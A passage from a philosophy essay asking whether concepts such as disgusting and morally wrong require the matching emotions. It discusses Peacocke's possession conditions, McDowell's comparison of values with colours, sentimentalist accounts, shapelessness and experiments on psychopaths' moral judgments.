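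If she is right about what emotions are, Oliver-Skuse has a problem. Peacocke did not allow a possession condition for a concept to use that same concept in describing the thinker's state of mind. If feeling disgust at a drain already involves seeing it as falling under the concept disgusting, then anyone who feels disgust has the concept, and the input condition explains nothing. Oliver-Skuse needs an account on which a baby who spits out her sprouts can feel disgust without yet having any concept of the disgusting. That seems possible, but it requires identifying disgust by something other than the thought that a thing is disgusting, and Wiggins's account suggested that we could not fully do this.

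Blaiklock objects to Zagzebski's account of how people learn these concepts. She says people begin with judgments that express a present emotion, and only later learn to judge without feeling. He replies that if the early judgments are real judgments, they must already involve something she reserves for the later ones. A child who said "disgusting" whenever she felt disgust, and never otherwise, might only be voicing her feelings.

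The input condition faces a similar worry if we treat it as sufficient for having the concept. A child who meets only this condition readily calls things disgusting when they disgust her, but she can't yet wonder whether something that disgusts her is really disgusting, or learn from her brother that something under the sink is disgusting. Peacocke's account of red has a separate clause for things the thinker doesn't see, and an account of disgusting seems to need one for things that don't currently disgust her.

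Zagzebski discusses disgusting in a note, not among her main examples. She treats it as a special way of being offensive, and she is unsure whether offensive is more like rude or more like nauseating. She suspects that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would put disgusting close to nauseating. If disgusting does belong there, a person who calls a drain disgusting is mostly reporting its effect on her, and there is little for her to get wrong. But people who recoil from chocolate shaped like dog mess readily admit that it is not really disgusting, which suggests that they distinguish between the thing and its effect on them.

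### Which concepts, and which properties?

Frank provides a way to test other concepts. If a person could fully grasp a concept while treating the emotion as a mere sign, then the concept has no affective input condition. Funny seems to require one. A man who never found it natural to call a joke funny because it amused him, and did so only after checking that other people were amused too, would seem to have missed the point of the word. Boring is similar. As Zagzebski observes, we say that something is funny or boring *to* someone, but we also think people can be wrong. Most philosophy professors think that when Plato bores a student, someone is at fault, though it may be the professor for failing to show how interesting Plato is.

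The concept dangerous gives the opposite result. Blaiklock mentions the view that a thing is dangerous to someone if it is likely to harm them. On this view, a safety inspector who treats her own fear as a rough and fallible sign of danger understands danger perfectly well, and probably better than most people. Fearsome is a better candidate for a concept that requires an emotion, because accident statistics don't settle whether a thing is fearsome. This is also a reason not to rely too much on Irene.

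It is difficult to say which emotion would be the input for the concept good. People feel joy, admiration and gratitude about good things, and each seems to go with a narrower concept. Zagzebski places thin concepts such as good and right two steps away from judgments that express emotions, and doubts that people first acquire them through emotion. Even a single emotion can lead to different beliefs. In Blaiklock's example, someone finds that her housemate has left mouldy porridge in her favourite mug. Her anger might lead her to think that the state of the mug is very bad, or that the housemate is rude or inconsiderate. Anyone proposing an input condition for one of these concepts would have to explain why anger leads to a belief involving that concept in particular.

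Philosophers have also used the link between values and emotions to argue for anti-realism, the view that nothing is good or disgusting independently of how people feel. According to Blaiklock, projectivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard took the neo-sentimentalist formula to show that values are projections of our emotional responses and are not really in things. An input condition supports projectivism less than the identity claim did. It is a condition on what a thinker must be like to have the concept, which does not by itself make the property depend on thinkers. Even if only sighted people fully grasp the concept red, it does not follow that tomatoes would lose their colour if everyone went blind.

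On Peacocke's rule, the concept disgusting should refer to whatever property makes it correct to step from feeling disgust at something to believing that it is disgusting. If rotting meat, faeces and open sores merit the same judgment because they all carry disease, a realist can say that disgust detects a property that would exist without it. If they have nothing relevant in common except that people find them disgusting, the property is response-dependent. If nothing makes the step correct, nothing is disgusting, and a person who fully grasps the concept is compelled towards a belief that is always false.

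## Does the concept of moral wrong require moral feelings?

It is obvious which emotion a person would need to feel to have the concept of disgusting, but not which they would need for the concept of wrong, since people feel guilt, anger or contempt about acts they think wrong, and sometimes feel nothing. So even if Oliver-Skuse is right about disgusting, that doesn't settle whether moral concepts require moral feelings. Many philosophers who think moral concepts do require them rely on a comparison with colour that John McDowell's work made popular in the 1980s.

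### McDowell on colours and values

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be "queer", unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. McDowell replied that nobody finds colours queer, although we cannot explain what colours are without mentioning how things look to us. In *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, De Mesel identifies three similarities behind this comparison. Colours and values both essentially involve subjective responses. People can be mistaken about both, because a red thing is disposed to look red even when nobody is looking at it. We also often perceive both directly. For example, someone who sees children tormenting a cat doesn't need to work out that this is wrong.

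In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) finds a tension in McDowell's reply to Mackie. On one reading, McDowell vindicates realism about values but fails to answer Mackie, and on another he answers Mackie but puts realism in doubt.

On either reading, the comparison concerns what values are and how we detect them, so it does not yet show that someone without moral feelings lacks the concept wrong. The chemist who can't itch thinks of itching powder in terms of a sensation she never has, and a person who has never felt indignation might think of wrongness in a similar way. McDowell also held that values merit certain responses, whereas a red thing only has to cause a certain experience. That difference makes the concept wrong easier to have without the feeling, as the lunchbox example suggested.

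McDowell's idea that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows comes closer to what a sentimentalist needs. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, a defence of the comparison with colour, quotes McDowell's remark that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person". A good upbringing teaches people to notice what matters in a situation, and their feelings help them notice it. Someone without those feelings could not make up for it by memorising rules.

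Even if no rules capture moral judgment, it doesn't follow that it requires feelings. Semler considers a similar argument that nobody could program a robot to make moral judgments, because no rules capture moral judgment. She replies that this would be a problem with programming, not consciousness. A thinker who felt nothing could still deliberate case by case, as people do. If McDowell is right about rules, such a thinker would need some other way to pick out what matters, but he has not shown that there is none.

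### Prinz and Sinhababu on moral sentiments

Prinz (2007) tied moral concepts to feelings more directly. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, he argued that moral values rest on emotional responses that people acquire from their culture. He called a lasting disposition to have such emotions a *sentiment*. Someone with a sentiment of disapprobation towards stealing tends to feel guilty if she steals and angry if someone else does. To judge that stealing is wrong is to express this sentiment. A review of the book quotes his claim that when we call something wrong, "we convey our feelings and also aim to assert a fact". On his view, the fact is that the thing is an object of disapprobation.

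If Prinz is right, a person with no such sentiments cannot make moral judgments, at least in the ordinary way. But his view also implies that if our feelings had been different, different things would have been wrong. Koons thinks theories of this kind probably allow for possible worlds in which morality requires people to kick dogs. Prinz is a relativist and might accept this, but it is a lot to accept in order to defend a claim about concepts.

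Neil Sinhababu links moral concepts to feelings while avoiding relativism. He proposes that moral concepts apply to whatever accurate moral feelings objectively represent, a view Koh (2019) explains and defends in the thesis *Feeling Good*. Guilt about lying to a friend typically causes the belief that doing so is wrong, just as seeing a green surface causes the belief that it is green. The belief is about lying, not about the guilt, and someone who feels guilty may be mistaken. A philosopher who agreed with Mackie could accept Sinhababu's account of the concept and still conclude that nothing is wrong.

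Koh also uses colour to criticise the view that moral judgments are themselves feelings. Blind people judge that things are red without any experience of colour, so a colour judgment can't be a colour experience. If moral judgments are similar, they can't be emotions. This counts against Prinz's later position. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) describes that position as the claim that moral judgments consist in emotional responses because such responses are necessary and sufficient for them.

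Koh still thinks that fully grasping a moral concept requires at least the ability to have the relevant feeling. He argues that a person who has never seen green doesn't really know what green is, and that we should expect the same of moral concepts if they are like colour concepts. The argument therefore can't persuade anyone who doubts that moral and colour concepts are alike in this respect.

### Rodogno's blind woman

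Raffaele Rodogno gave a more detailed argument in 2016, while discussing whether robots could be moral agents. According to Semler, who rejects the argument, Rodogno thought that having a concept roughly means using it appropriately and accurately. Rodogno then claimed that people can correctly use the concept of wrong only if they "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". This presumably means knowing when emotions such as guilt and indignation are called for.

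Rodogno compared the concept of wrong with the concept of red. He described a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But he thought she could not grasp how colours are connected with happiness, tiredness or calm, because these connections depend on what it is like to see the colours. He concluded that someone without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp some aspects of morality.

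She is much like the blind device user. Peacocke would object that she doesn't base her judgements that things are red on how they look, but Rodogno objects that she can't follow certain connections between colours and moods. Rodogno's is the weaker reason to deny that she has the concept, because plenty of sighted people find blue no more calming than brown, and nobody would say that they lack the concept blue.

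Semler similarly thinks it is far too strict to say that the blind woman lacks the concept red because she can't make certain inferences. She adds that philosophers who argue about Mary assume that Mary has the concept before she leaves her black-and-white room. That assumption doesn't settle the matter, because Mary could have had one concept of red and gained another when she left, or could have only partly grasped the concept beforehand.

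Semler is asking what a moral agent needs, so she can allow for a partial grasp of a concept. She concedes that nobody fully possesses the concept of pain without knowing how pain feels. But she says that nobody fully possesses any concept, and that someone who knew everything else about pain would know enough to have moral obligations. They would know how pain affects what people do, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad.

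This seems right about obligations, but it does not settle what full possession of the concept requires. Full possession in Peacocke's sense is quite ordinary, since a sighted person can meet every part of his condition for red without knowing everything about red. A sentimentalist can therefore accept what Semler says about moral agents and still hold that people who feel nothing only partly grasp the concept of moral wrong.

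Semler also argues that the blind woman can learn the connections she supposedly misses. Other people can tell her that blue is calming, and neuroscientists may be able to explain why. She might work out for herself that red goes with anger, since fire and blood are red. Rodogno could reply that she still doesn't understand the calming effect of blue the way someone looking at the sea does. This has no obvious counterpart in the moral case. A person who has never felt guilt can learn that guilt often follows wrongdoing, that it may fade after forgiveness, and that a driver can feel it about an accident he could not have prevented. If she is missing something about wrongness, rather than about guilt, Rodogno needs to say what it is.

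Finally, Semler denies that we can assume an unfeeling agent would misuse the concept. Her example is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It would use "wrong" in the same way as its human twin.

This is a good reply to Rodogno, who explained having a concept in terms of using it correctly. It is less effective against someone who follows Peacocke. A zombie has no experiences to base its judgments on, so it fails his condition for having the concept red even if it sorts red things correctly. Someone who accepted a similar condition for wrong, with felt indignation in place of the red′ experience, would say that the zombie lacks that concept too. Semler would then need an argument other than the zombie example to show that the condition is false.

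### Peacocke's moral rationalism

Peacocke's moral philosophy is surprisingly unlike his account of red. In "Moral Rationalism" (2004) and the last chapters of *The Realm of Reason* (2005 edition), he defended the view that basic moral principles are *a priori*, meaning that people can be justified in believing them without evidence from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* gives the easy example that all murder is wrong. Few people deny that we can know this a priori, but the interesting claim is that we can also know a priori some principles that are not true by definition, perhaps that it is wrong to cause pain for no reason. We need biology to tell whether boiling a lobster alive causes it pain, but on a rationalist view we don't need any science to know the principle.

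Fink, reviewing the book in *Christopher Peacocke*, says that Peacocke compares the status of moral principles with that of arithmetic and logic. Peacocke denies that moral facts cause our moral beliefs, but he also denies that moral claims are subjective or depend on minds. Someone who thinks moral principles are a priori has a clear reason to reject the subjective view. If the wrongness of cruelty consisted in people's disapproval, we would need evidence about people to know that cruelty is wrong, and we don't seem to need any. Counting only people's actual feelings would not avoid this problem, because we need evidence to find out what people actually feel.

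Even Sinhababu thinks colour and morality differ here. Koh reports Sinhababu's example of aliens who have the reverse of our colour experiences and admire those who torture the young to death. It is fairly plausible that their colour beliefs are free from error, but much less plausible that their moral beliefs are.

A sentimentalist about concepts can agree with all of this. Even if wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, grasping the concept might require them. Peacocke does give emotions a role in moral knowledge. According to Fink, he thinks moral emotions represent things as being a certain way and can entitle people to make moral judgments, much as seeing a proof can entitle someone to believe a theorem. A student needs her eyes to follow a proof on the blackboard, but the truth of the theorem doesn't depend on her eyesight. Similarly, someone who feels indignant when a guard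 humiliates a prisoner may come to see that this is wrong, although her indignation doesn't make it wrong.

Fink adds that, for Peacocke, whether an emotion is true depends on whether the person experiences it as correct. If Fink's report is accurate, this claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Peacocke's view, because a bigot may experience his contempt as entirely correct.

The comparison with proofs also suggests that the concept does not require the feeling. Mathematicians understood Fermat's last theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. If emotions are like proofs, a person might need emotions to know that something is wrong, but not to understand the claim that it is wrong.

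Another part of the book is more encouraging for sentimentalists. Peacocke holds that when someone is entitled to move from one mental state to another, the nature of those states and their contents explains why the move tends to lead to the truth. If indignation entitles someone to judge that an act is wrong, part of the explanation might be that the concept wrong has a built-in connection with indignation. But the explanation might instead be that indignation already represents the act as wrong, and the person simply accepts what it represents. Sentimentalists would then face the problem that Zagzebski's view of emotions raised for Oliver-Skuse, because a person would need some way of representing wrongness before she could be indignant.

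### Wedgwood on "ought"

A moral concept might get its distinctive role from decisions rather than feelings. Ralph Wedgwood proposed this for "ought" in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). On his account, a person who accepts that she ought to visit her father is committed to planning to visit him. If she accepts this but plans to stay at home, she is irrational, just as she would be if she accepted "p and q" but rejected p. The reference of "ought" is then whatever would make such plans correct. This is close to Peacocke's treatment of "and", except that the step from accepting the "ought" judgement leads to a plan instead of a belief.

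Anyone who can make and revise plans could have this concept. The daughter wouldn't need to feel warmth towards her father or guilt about neglecting him. She also wouldn't always have to do what she thought she ought to, because people sometimes fail to make the plans their judgments commit them to. Smith had used the device user's case against people who claim to make moral judgments without ever being moved by them, arguing that reliable use of the words proves no more for them than for her.

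A sentimentalist can accept what Wedgwood says about "ought" and deny that it explains "wrong". Someone who expects rain ought to take an umbrella, but forgetting it would not be wrong. John Stuart Mill thought that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to suffer for it, even if only from a bad conscience. On Allan Gibbard's similar account, an act is wrong when it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to feel angry.

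If Mill or Gibbard is right, we can't explain the difference between wrong and unwise without mentioning moral feelings. But on their accounts, thinking that an act is wrong involves thinking about these feelings. As with "merits disgust", someone who couldn't feel guilty could still think that an act warrants guilt, as long as she had learned what guilt is. Rationalists can also explain the difference in other ways, for instance by saying that moral requirements apply to people whatever they want, whereas advice to take an umbrella doesn't apply to someone who enjoys getting wet.

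### Arguing about what is wrong

Suppose a customer takes a red shirt out of a shop to check its colour in daylight, then claims it is green. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, says that either something is wrong with the customer's eyes or he is pretending. The customer can't defend his claim by giving reasons for seeing the shirt as green.

In moral matters, we expect people to have reasons. In another of Jaffro's examples, someone who hates his neighbour's garden dwarfs wonders whether to tell him so. He might decide against it because the neighbour has a right to put dwarfs there, is very sensitive about them, or because the two of them have to go on living side by side. Arguments like these can change both what a person thinks he should do and how he feels. As Jaffro notes, Gibbard observed that feelings respond to judgments in a way that colour experience does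 not. De Mesel makes a similar point about perception. It makes no sense to tell someone to try to see a white thing as black, but we can urge her to try to see as good an act she had seen as bad, and she may succeed.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who models wrong on red. On Peacocke's account, the step from the red′ experience to the judgment normally needs no further support. But if someone says that it was wrong of a man to read his friend's diary, we can ask her why, and "because it makes me indignant" is a poor answer. If she learns that the friend asked him to read it, she should change her mind even if she still feels indignant. She should also change her mind about a plate's colour if she learns that the plate is under a red lamp, but the lamp changed only how the plate looked, whereas the friend's request is a fact about what the man did and makes his act innocent.

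Sentimentalists have a reply that goes back to Hume, who said in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that much reasoning often has to come before a moral sentiment, so that we can see its object properly. On this view, we reach the verdict by feeling once argument has given us the facts about the diary. Some defenders of McDowell go further and make judgment part of the response itself. McCauley quotes Margaret Little's description of moral sensibility as a practice of responding that is "partly constituted by judgments of appropriateness".

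This explains why reasons can count for or against moral responses, but it makes the feeling look less important, because it is unclear what someone would be missing if she made all the same judgments of appropriateness and felt nothing. A follower of Hume will say that she couldn't make those judgments, because facts don't yield a verdict until someone feels something about them. A follower of Peacocke will say that she can get from the facts to the verdict by using a principle she knows a priori. Much of the dispute about whether the concept requires feelings is about whether getting from the facts to the verdict requires them.

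De Mesel thinks that defenders of moral perception should compare seeing wrongness with seeing emotions in other people. Someone who mistakes tears of joy for tears of grief can look at the face again and see it differently, perhaps because a friend has urged her to. We also expect people to keep developing their sensitivity to emotions and moral values throughout their lives, but not their sensitivity to colours. This may be a better model of moral perception, but it gives less support to the claim that moral concepts require moral feelings, because it is far from obvious that only people who have grieved can see that someone else is grieving.

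### Guilt, anger and contempt

The concept red is associated with a characteristic kind of visual experience, but no single emotion is associated with the concept wrong. After a theft, the thief may feel guilty, the victim angry and a bystander contemptuous, and all of them may think that the theft was wrong. People can also feel these emotions without judging that anyone has done wrong, as when a chess player is angry about losing a fair game.

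Prinz can reply that the concept requires a sentiment, not a particular emotion. A parent's love for a child may lead to pride, worry or relief, depending on what happens, and disapprobation may similarly lead to guilt in one case and anger in another. But he has to say what disapprobation is without describing it as what people feel towards acts they think wrong. The chess player's anger shows that a disposition to get angry is not enough for disapprobation.

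In *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, Kauppinen discusses a related difficulty for the view that to think an act wrong is essentially to disapprove of it. People also disapprove of bad grammar, so its defenders must explain what makes disapproval moral. Kauppinen, a sentimentalist, appeals to impartial sympathy, starting from Hume's remark about considering a character without reference to our own interests. This would exclude the chess player, whose anger is about her own defeat. But if anger becomes moral only when a person sets her own interests aside, then the concept depends on her ability to take an impartial point of view as well as on what she feels. A sentimentalist still needs to show that someone who could take that point of view without feeling anything would lack the concept.

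### Judging without feeling

A student who feels only boredom may, like the historian thinking about medieval sewers, conclude that a Roman general was wrong to massacre his prisoners. This is a good objection to the view that every moral judgment is an emotion, but it doesn't show that the concept of wrong differs from the concept of red, because Peacocke's account of red also allows for judgments about unseen things, such as the tomatoes in the closed cupboard.

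Prinz could say that the student has a sentiment of disapprobation towards massacres, which would have made her angry if she had been there. Kauppinen accepts that people do not always reach their moral judgments through impartial sympathy, and defends a view he calls historical sentimentalism against this challenge. A sentimentalist can also say that the student's judgment depends on attitudes she formed earlier, when she did feel something for the victims of cruelty.

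Feelings that fade are harder to deal with. McCauley discusses an objection by Elijah Millgram, who pointed out that a joke is no longer funny by the hundredth telling. If wrongness were like funniness, people who had grown used to holocausts could apparently say that the hundredth was not really wrong. Millgram put another objection into verse in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. Paint can turn a red thing green, so if values were like colours, a similar intervention should be able to change them. A propaganda film that made a massacre look noble might then make the massacre right.

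McCauley replies that McDowell never meant values to be like colours in every respect, and that a wrong act merits a certain response whether or not it gets one. He also thinks that a virtuous person's response would not fade, and that moral situations do not repeat as knock-knock jokes do. The point about merit answers both objections, since neither boredom nor propaganda changes what response a massacre merits. The other replies are less convincing, because good people who work in war zones can become numb, and one massacre can be very like another.

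A judge who no longer feels horror at massacres can still tell that the latest one is as wrong as the first. A sentimentalist might compare her to someone who knows that the tomatoes in the cupboard are red because they are the same kind as the ones on the table. But someone who had never seen a tomato would find it hard to know which of its features make it look red. The judge can explain what makes the massacre wrong, such as the suffering it caused and the innocence of the victims, without mentioning her horror. A colleague who had never felt horror could reach the same verdict for the same reasons, unless such feelings are the only way to learn that suffering and innocence matter.

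## Can those who lack the feelings still apply moral concepts correctly?

McDowell argued that the colleague who has never felt horror would sooner or later make mistakes. She might agree with the judge about this massacre and the previous one, but she would not know what to say about a case unlike any she had met. If he was right, people without moral feelings lack more than a feeling that accompanies their judgments, and their mistakes would eventually show this.

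### McDowell's outsider

In a 1981 paper on following rules, McDowell imagined an outsider who tries to learn a community's word for some virtue while ignoring what its members admire. He doubted that she could learn to predict when they would use the word. Koons (2001) sets out this argument and rejects it in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*.

Suppose an anthropologist who feels nothing about suffering wants to learn the word "cruel". She lists everything her hosts call cruel and describes each case without evaluating it. Her list includes boys who pull a cat's tail, a guard who burns a prisoner's letters, and a woman who tells her shy guest that nobody else wanted to invite him. Her hosts don't call the dentist cruel, although he causes more pain than the woman does. A teacher then reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class, and the anthropologist has to decide whether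 this is cruel too.

McDowell accepted that if one act is cruel and another is not, they must differ in some other way as well. But cruel acts may not all share a feature that we can describe without evaluating them. However long the anthropologist's list becomes, she may have no way to group just those acts together in the terms she is using. Philosophers call a set of acts like this *shapeless*. If cruel acts are shapeless, she can't work out from her list what to say about the teacher. Her hosts know at once, and McDowell explains this by saying that they have concerns she lacks.

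McDowell was attacking the theory that a value judgment has two separate parts: a person detects an ordinary feature of an act, then takes up an attitude towards it. If that theory were true, the anthropologist could learn to detect the feature without having the attitude. McDowell called this separation the "disentangling manoeuvre" and doubted that it is always possible. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who think thick concepts cannot be split this way must accept shapelessness, and with it radical forms of holism and particularism. Holists think a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, and particularists doubt that moral judgment depends on general principles. Many philosophers reject both views, so they have reason to reject McDowell's premise.

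### Learning from a limited number of examples

One of the best-known objections to shapelessness concerns how people learn moral words. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) begins with a case in which we hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Each change follows new information about what happened, all of which we can describe without moral words.

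They argue that the acts a moral word covers must therefore have something descriptive in common. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts wrong, then calls other acts wrong without further lessons. If those acts followed no pattern, the examples could not have taught her how to do this. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that they also accuse the defenders of shapelessness of violating a platitude, roughly that whether a word applies to something depends on what the thing is like. Tsu defends shapelessness against this charge, but calls his defence limited.

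A pattern can exist even if nobody can state it. English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds odd, although few could give the rule. So there could be a pattern even if McDowell is right that no set of rules captures what a good person knows.

A defender of McDowell can also accept that there is a pattern and say that people need feelings to pick it up. Two children may hear adults call the same twenty acts cruel. If one of them winces each time, her wincing may help her classify the twenty-first act, while the other has to search through countless features of those acts for the ones that matter. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't rule this out. But if there is a pattern, a learner without feelings might still find it if she had enough examples and a good enough memory.

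### Belief, money and cruelty

Koons is willing to grant that moral concepts are shapeless. He thinks this shows only that a person needs the concept cruel to see what cruel acts have in common, not that she needs a particular feeling to have the concept. He compares cruelty with belief. Endlessly many different machines could probably have beliefs, and their inner states might have nothing in common except that they were all beliefs. Yet nobody needs a special emotion to apply the word "belief". Money is similar, since coins, cowrie shells and entries in a bank's computer have no interesting physical feature in common. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen also argues that general factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain why evaluative words seem shapeless.

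McDowell's defenders can answer that we know what unites beliefs, which is roughly that they combine with desires to explain what people do. The comparison helps only if something could also unite cruel acts for a person who felt nothing about them. One plausible candidate is that someone causes suffering and either enjoys it or doesn't care. The anthropologist could use this to classify the teacher with the love letter. A similar candidate is harder to find for "wrong", which covers massacres, broken promises and reading a friend's diary. McDowell's argument therefore seems stronger for "wrong" than for "cruel", although "cruel" is one of the standard examples.

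Koons takes McDowell to claim that an outsider must share our emotional nature to follow our moral concepts. But McDowell makes a weaker claim in the passage Koons quotes. He says that someone who doesn't share people's admiration need have no difficulty predicting how they will use the word. He doubts only that someone could do this "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". An outsider might make sense of people's admiration without feeling it.

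Koons illustrates this possibility with an example from Gopal Sreenivasan. A tribe believes that it is superior to everyone else and calls certain people "plonk", which implies that their interests count for no more than an animal's. A visitor who thinks the tribe's belief is false will never agree that anyone is plonk. She can still master the word without sharing the tribe's pride, but she has to understand what part that pride plays in the word's use, including what the members are proud of and how they show it.

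The visitor has presumably been proud of something herself, so she is a poor guide to what a person with no feelings could do. Some of Koons's evidence from psychology has the same problem. He quotes Michael Stocker's remark that successful confidence tricksters and interrogators can have evaluative knowledge "without having the relevant emotions". A trickster who feels no pity for his victim may know from his own life what it is like to be lonely or ashamed. Such people show that someone can understand a value without feeling the matching emotion at the time, but they may be relying on other emotions.

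Koons also mentions Robert Harris, who murdered for the thrill of it and, according to Koons, knew that it was wrong and did not care. If this description is accurate, Harris could apply the concept without sharing the concerns of those who taught it to him. But he could also have called the murders wrong if he had known only that other people would condemn him. Koons does not need to settle this. He agrees with McDowell that moral agents need some emotional responses, and claims only that people without them can tell which acts a moral concept covers.

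### Predicting the insiders

The anthropologist has been looking for something cruel acts have in common, but she could study her hosts instead. Koons describes Martians who have a moral concept that humans can't grasp. Sometimes a human does something that makes every Martian nearby run away screaming and kill themselves, and humans see no pattern in these acts. Koons says that a human who ignored a Martian's warning would be behaving badly. The human ought to defer to those who have the concept, much as someone with deferential possession relies on people who grasp a concept fully.

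Deferring in this way requires a Martian who is willing to give warnings. Suppose instead that a scientist has studied Martians for years and knows how they perceive things, what they remember and what has upset them before. When a colleague is about to do something new, she can work out that it would make the Martians panic, and she can tell him to stop. She doesn't need to know what else the acts that cause panic have in common, because their shared effect is enough for her purposes.

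McDowell's argument does not rule this out. Shapelessness concerns what an outsider can see in the acts when she describes them without evaluating them, so she can still use facts about how the insiders respond. McDowell might say that she has then begun to make sense of their horror. He is right if that means knowing what causes it, but a person can know what causes horror without ever having felt it.

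However, the scientist's predictions track the Martians' mistakes as well as their insights. If a liar convinces them that a harmless handshake is one of the forbidden acts, she will correctly predict that they will panic, but she would be wrong to conclude that the handshake is forbidden. Predicting how they would react without the lie would not solve the problem, because prejudice, fatigue and self-interest also cause mistakes. To correct for these, she would need to know which influences make a Martian's judgment worse. It is therefore easier to predict what people call wrong than what is wrong, and an experiment can test the first ability without testing the second.

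### Prisoners and playground rules

Hume knew of nobody who entirely lacked moral sentiments, but psychologists have since studied psychopaths, who seem to have fewer of them than most people. Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which includes a lack of remorse and empathy, shallow emotions, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Psychopaths typically reason normally. Koh warns that psychopathy is a matter of degree, and that in most cases a psychopath's brain looks much like anyone else's. Someone with shallow emotions still has some, so even clear results about psychopaths would not show what a person with no moral feelings could do.

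The most influential experiments adapt a test in which psychologists ask small children whether hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces this test to Elliot Turiel, who began his experiments in the 1970s. Turiel held that children express a moral judgment when they say hitting would still be wrong, and a judgment about convention when they say calling a teacher by her first name is wrong only if a rule forbids it.

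In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners drew the distinction much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths responded to both kinds of misdeed alike. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not have normal moral concepts, and Prinz took this to support his view that emotion is part of those concepts.

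The direction of the mistake makes this conclusion less convincing. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that none of the misdeeds would be acceptable, no matter who permitted them. One might expect the opposite from people who feel no guilt, that they would treat hitting as just another broken rule, and the philosopher Neil Levy has written that for psychopaths all offences are merely conventional. Blair suggested that the prisoners were trying to make a good impression, but he still thought that they lacked moral knowledge. That view has some plausibility, since a prisoner who knew the difference between moral and conventional offences might have realised that outrage at talking in class would not impress anyone. But if the prisoners were not answering sincerely, it is hard to tell what they knew.

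Blair's version of the test also relied on how serious people thought each misdeed was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Shoemaker cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children failed to distinguish moral misdeeds from conventional ones when the two were equally serious. Failing the test is therefore not good evidence that psychopaths lack moral concepts, unless we are willing to say that these children lacked them too.

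In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested whether 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy could identify morally wrong acts. To keep the offenders from simply condemning everything, the researchers told them that members of society had rated exactly half of the acts on a list as morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

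This study is much larger than Blair's, but it doesn't simply overturn his result. Koh reports the philosopher Victor Kumar's objection that the new task was easier because the prisoners knew that half the acts belonged in each group, so they could use the answers they were sure of to work out the others. Some of the results also fit the idea that feelings help. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores made no difference to their accuracy, but those who scored higher on the emotional and antisocial parts of psychopathy were less accurate.

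Blair's study provides weak evidence that psychopaths apply moral concepts badly, and the 2012 study provides better evidence that many of them apply those concepts about as well as other prisoners. The 2012 study provides less evidence about whether they fully possess those concepts, because the prisoners had to say which acts society had rated as wrong, and the scientist studying Martians could do the same for Martian society. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) makes a similar point, that someone might pick out the acts society rates as wrong and still not properly understand the concept.

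*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study of American workers that tried to separate the two abilities by asking some people for their own verdict on moral dilemmas and others for society's. If psychopathic people differ from others only in misunderstanding what society thinks, it should make no difference which question they answer. If they fully understand society's views but have different standards of their own, the difference should appear only in their own verdicts. The results suggest that misunderstanding and different standards both play a part.

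The choice of cases may also matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas mostly test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to anyone's distress. The paper separated physical harm from emotional distress in samples from the general public and found that psychopathy affected some judgments. McDowell would predict roughly this, since people without the usual feelings would do well on textbook cases and worse where they needed to notice that someone was frightened. Alternatively, psychopathic people might notice the fear but not think it matters much.

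Kumar himself thinks that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts. He thinks that people normally take a moral wrong to be serious, wrong everywhere, wrong whatever the authorities say and wrong as a matter of objective fact, and that someone who expects one of these features usually expects the others. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Judith Smetana told children that an act with a made-up name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. Most concluded that piggling was serious and would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. The children could hardly have felt anything about piggling, since they had no idea what it was. They applied part of the concept by inference alone, although they had presumably felt guilty or indignant about other things.

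Kumar holds that emotion helps people develop the capacity for moral judgment but isn't needed each time they judge. This would explain why people with shallow emotions end up with only a partial grasp of moral concepts. It also suggests that someone who develops normally and later loses the feelings should still judge well.

### Losing the feelings as an adult

In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies drew attention to people in much the same situation. As adults, they had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the lower forehead. Such patients often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but they behave irresponsibly and their emotional responses become much weaker. For example, they may not sweat slightly more when they look at disturbing pictures, as people usually do.

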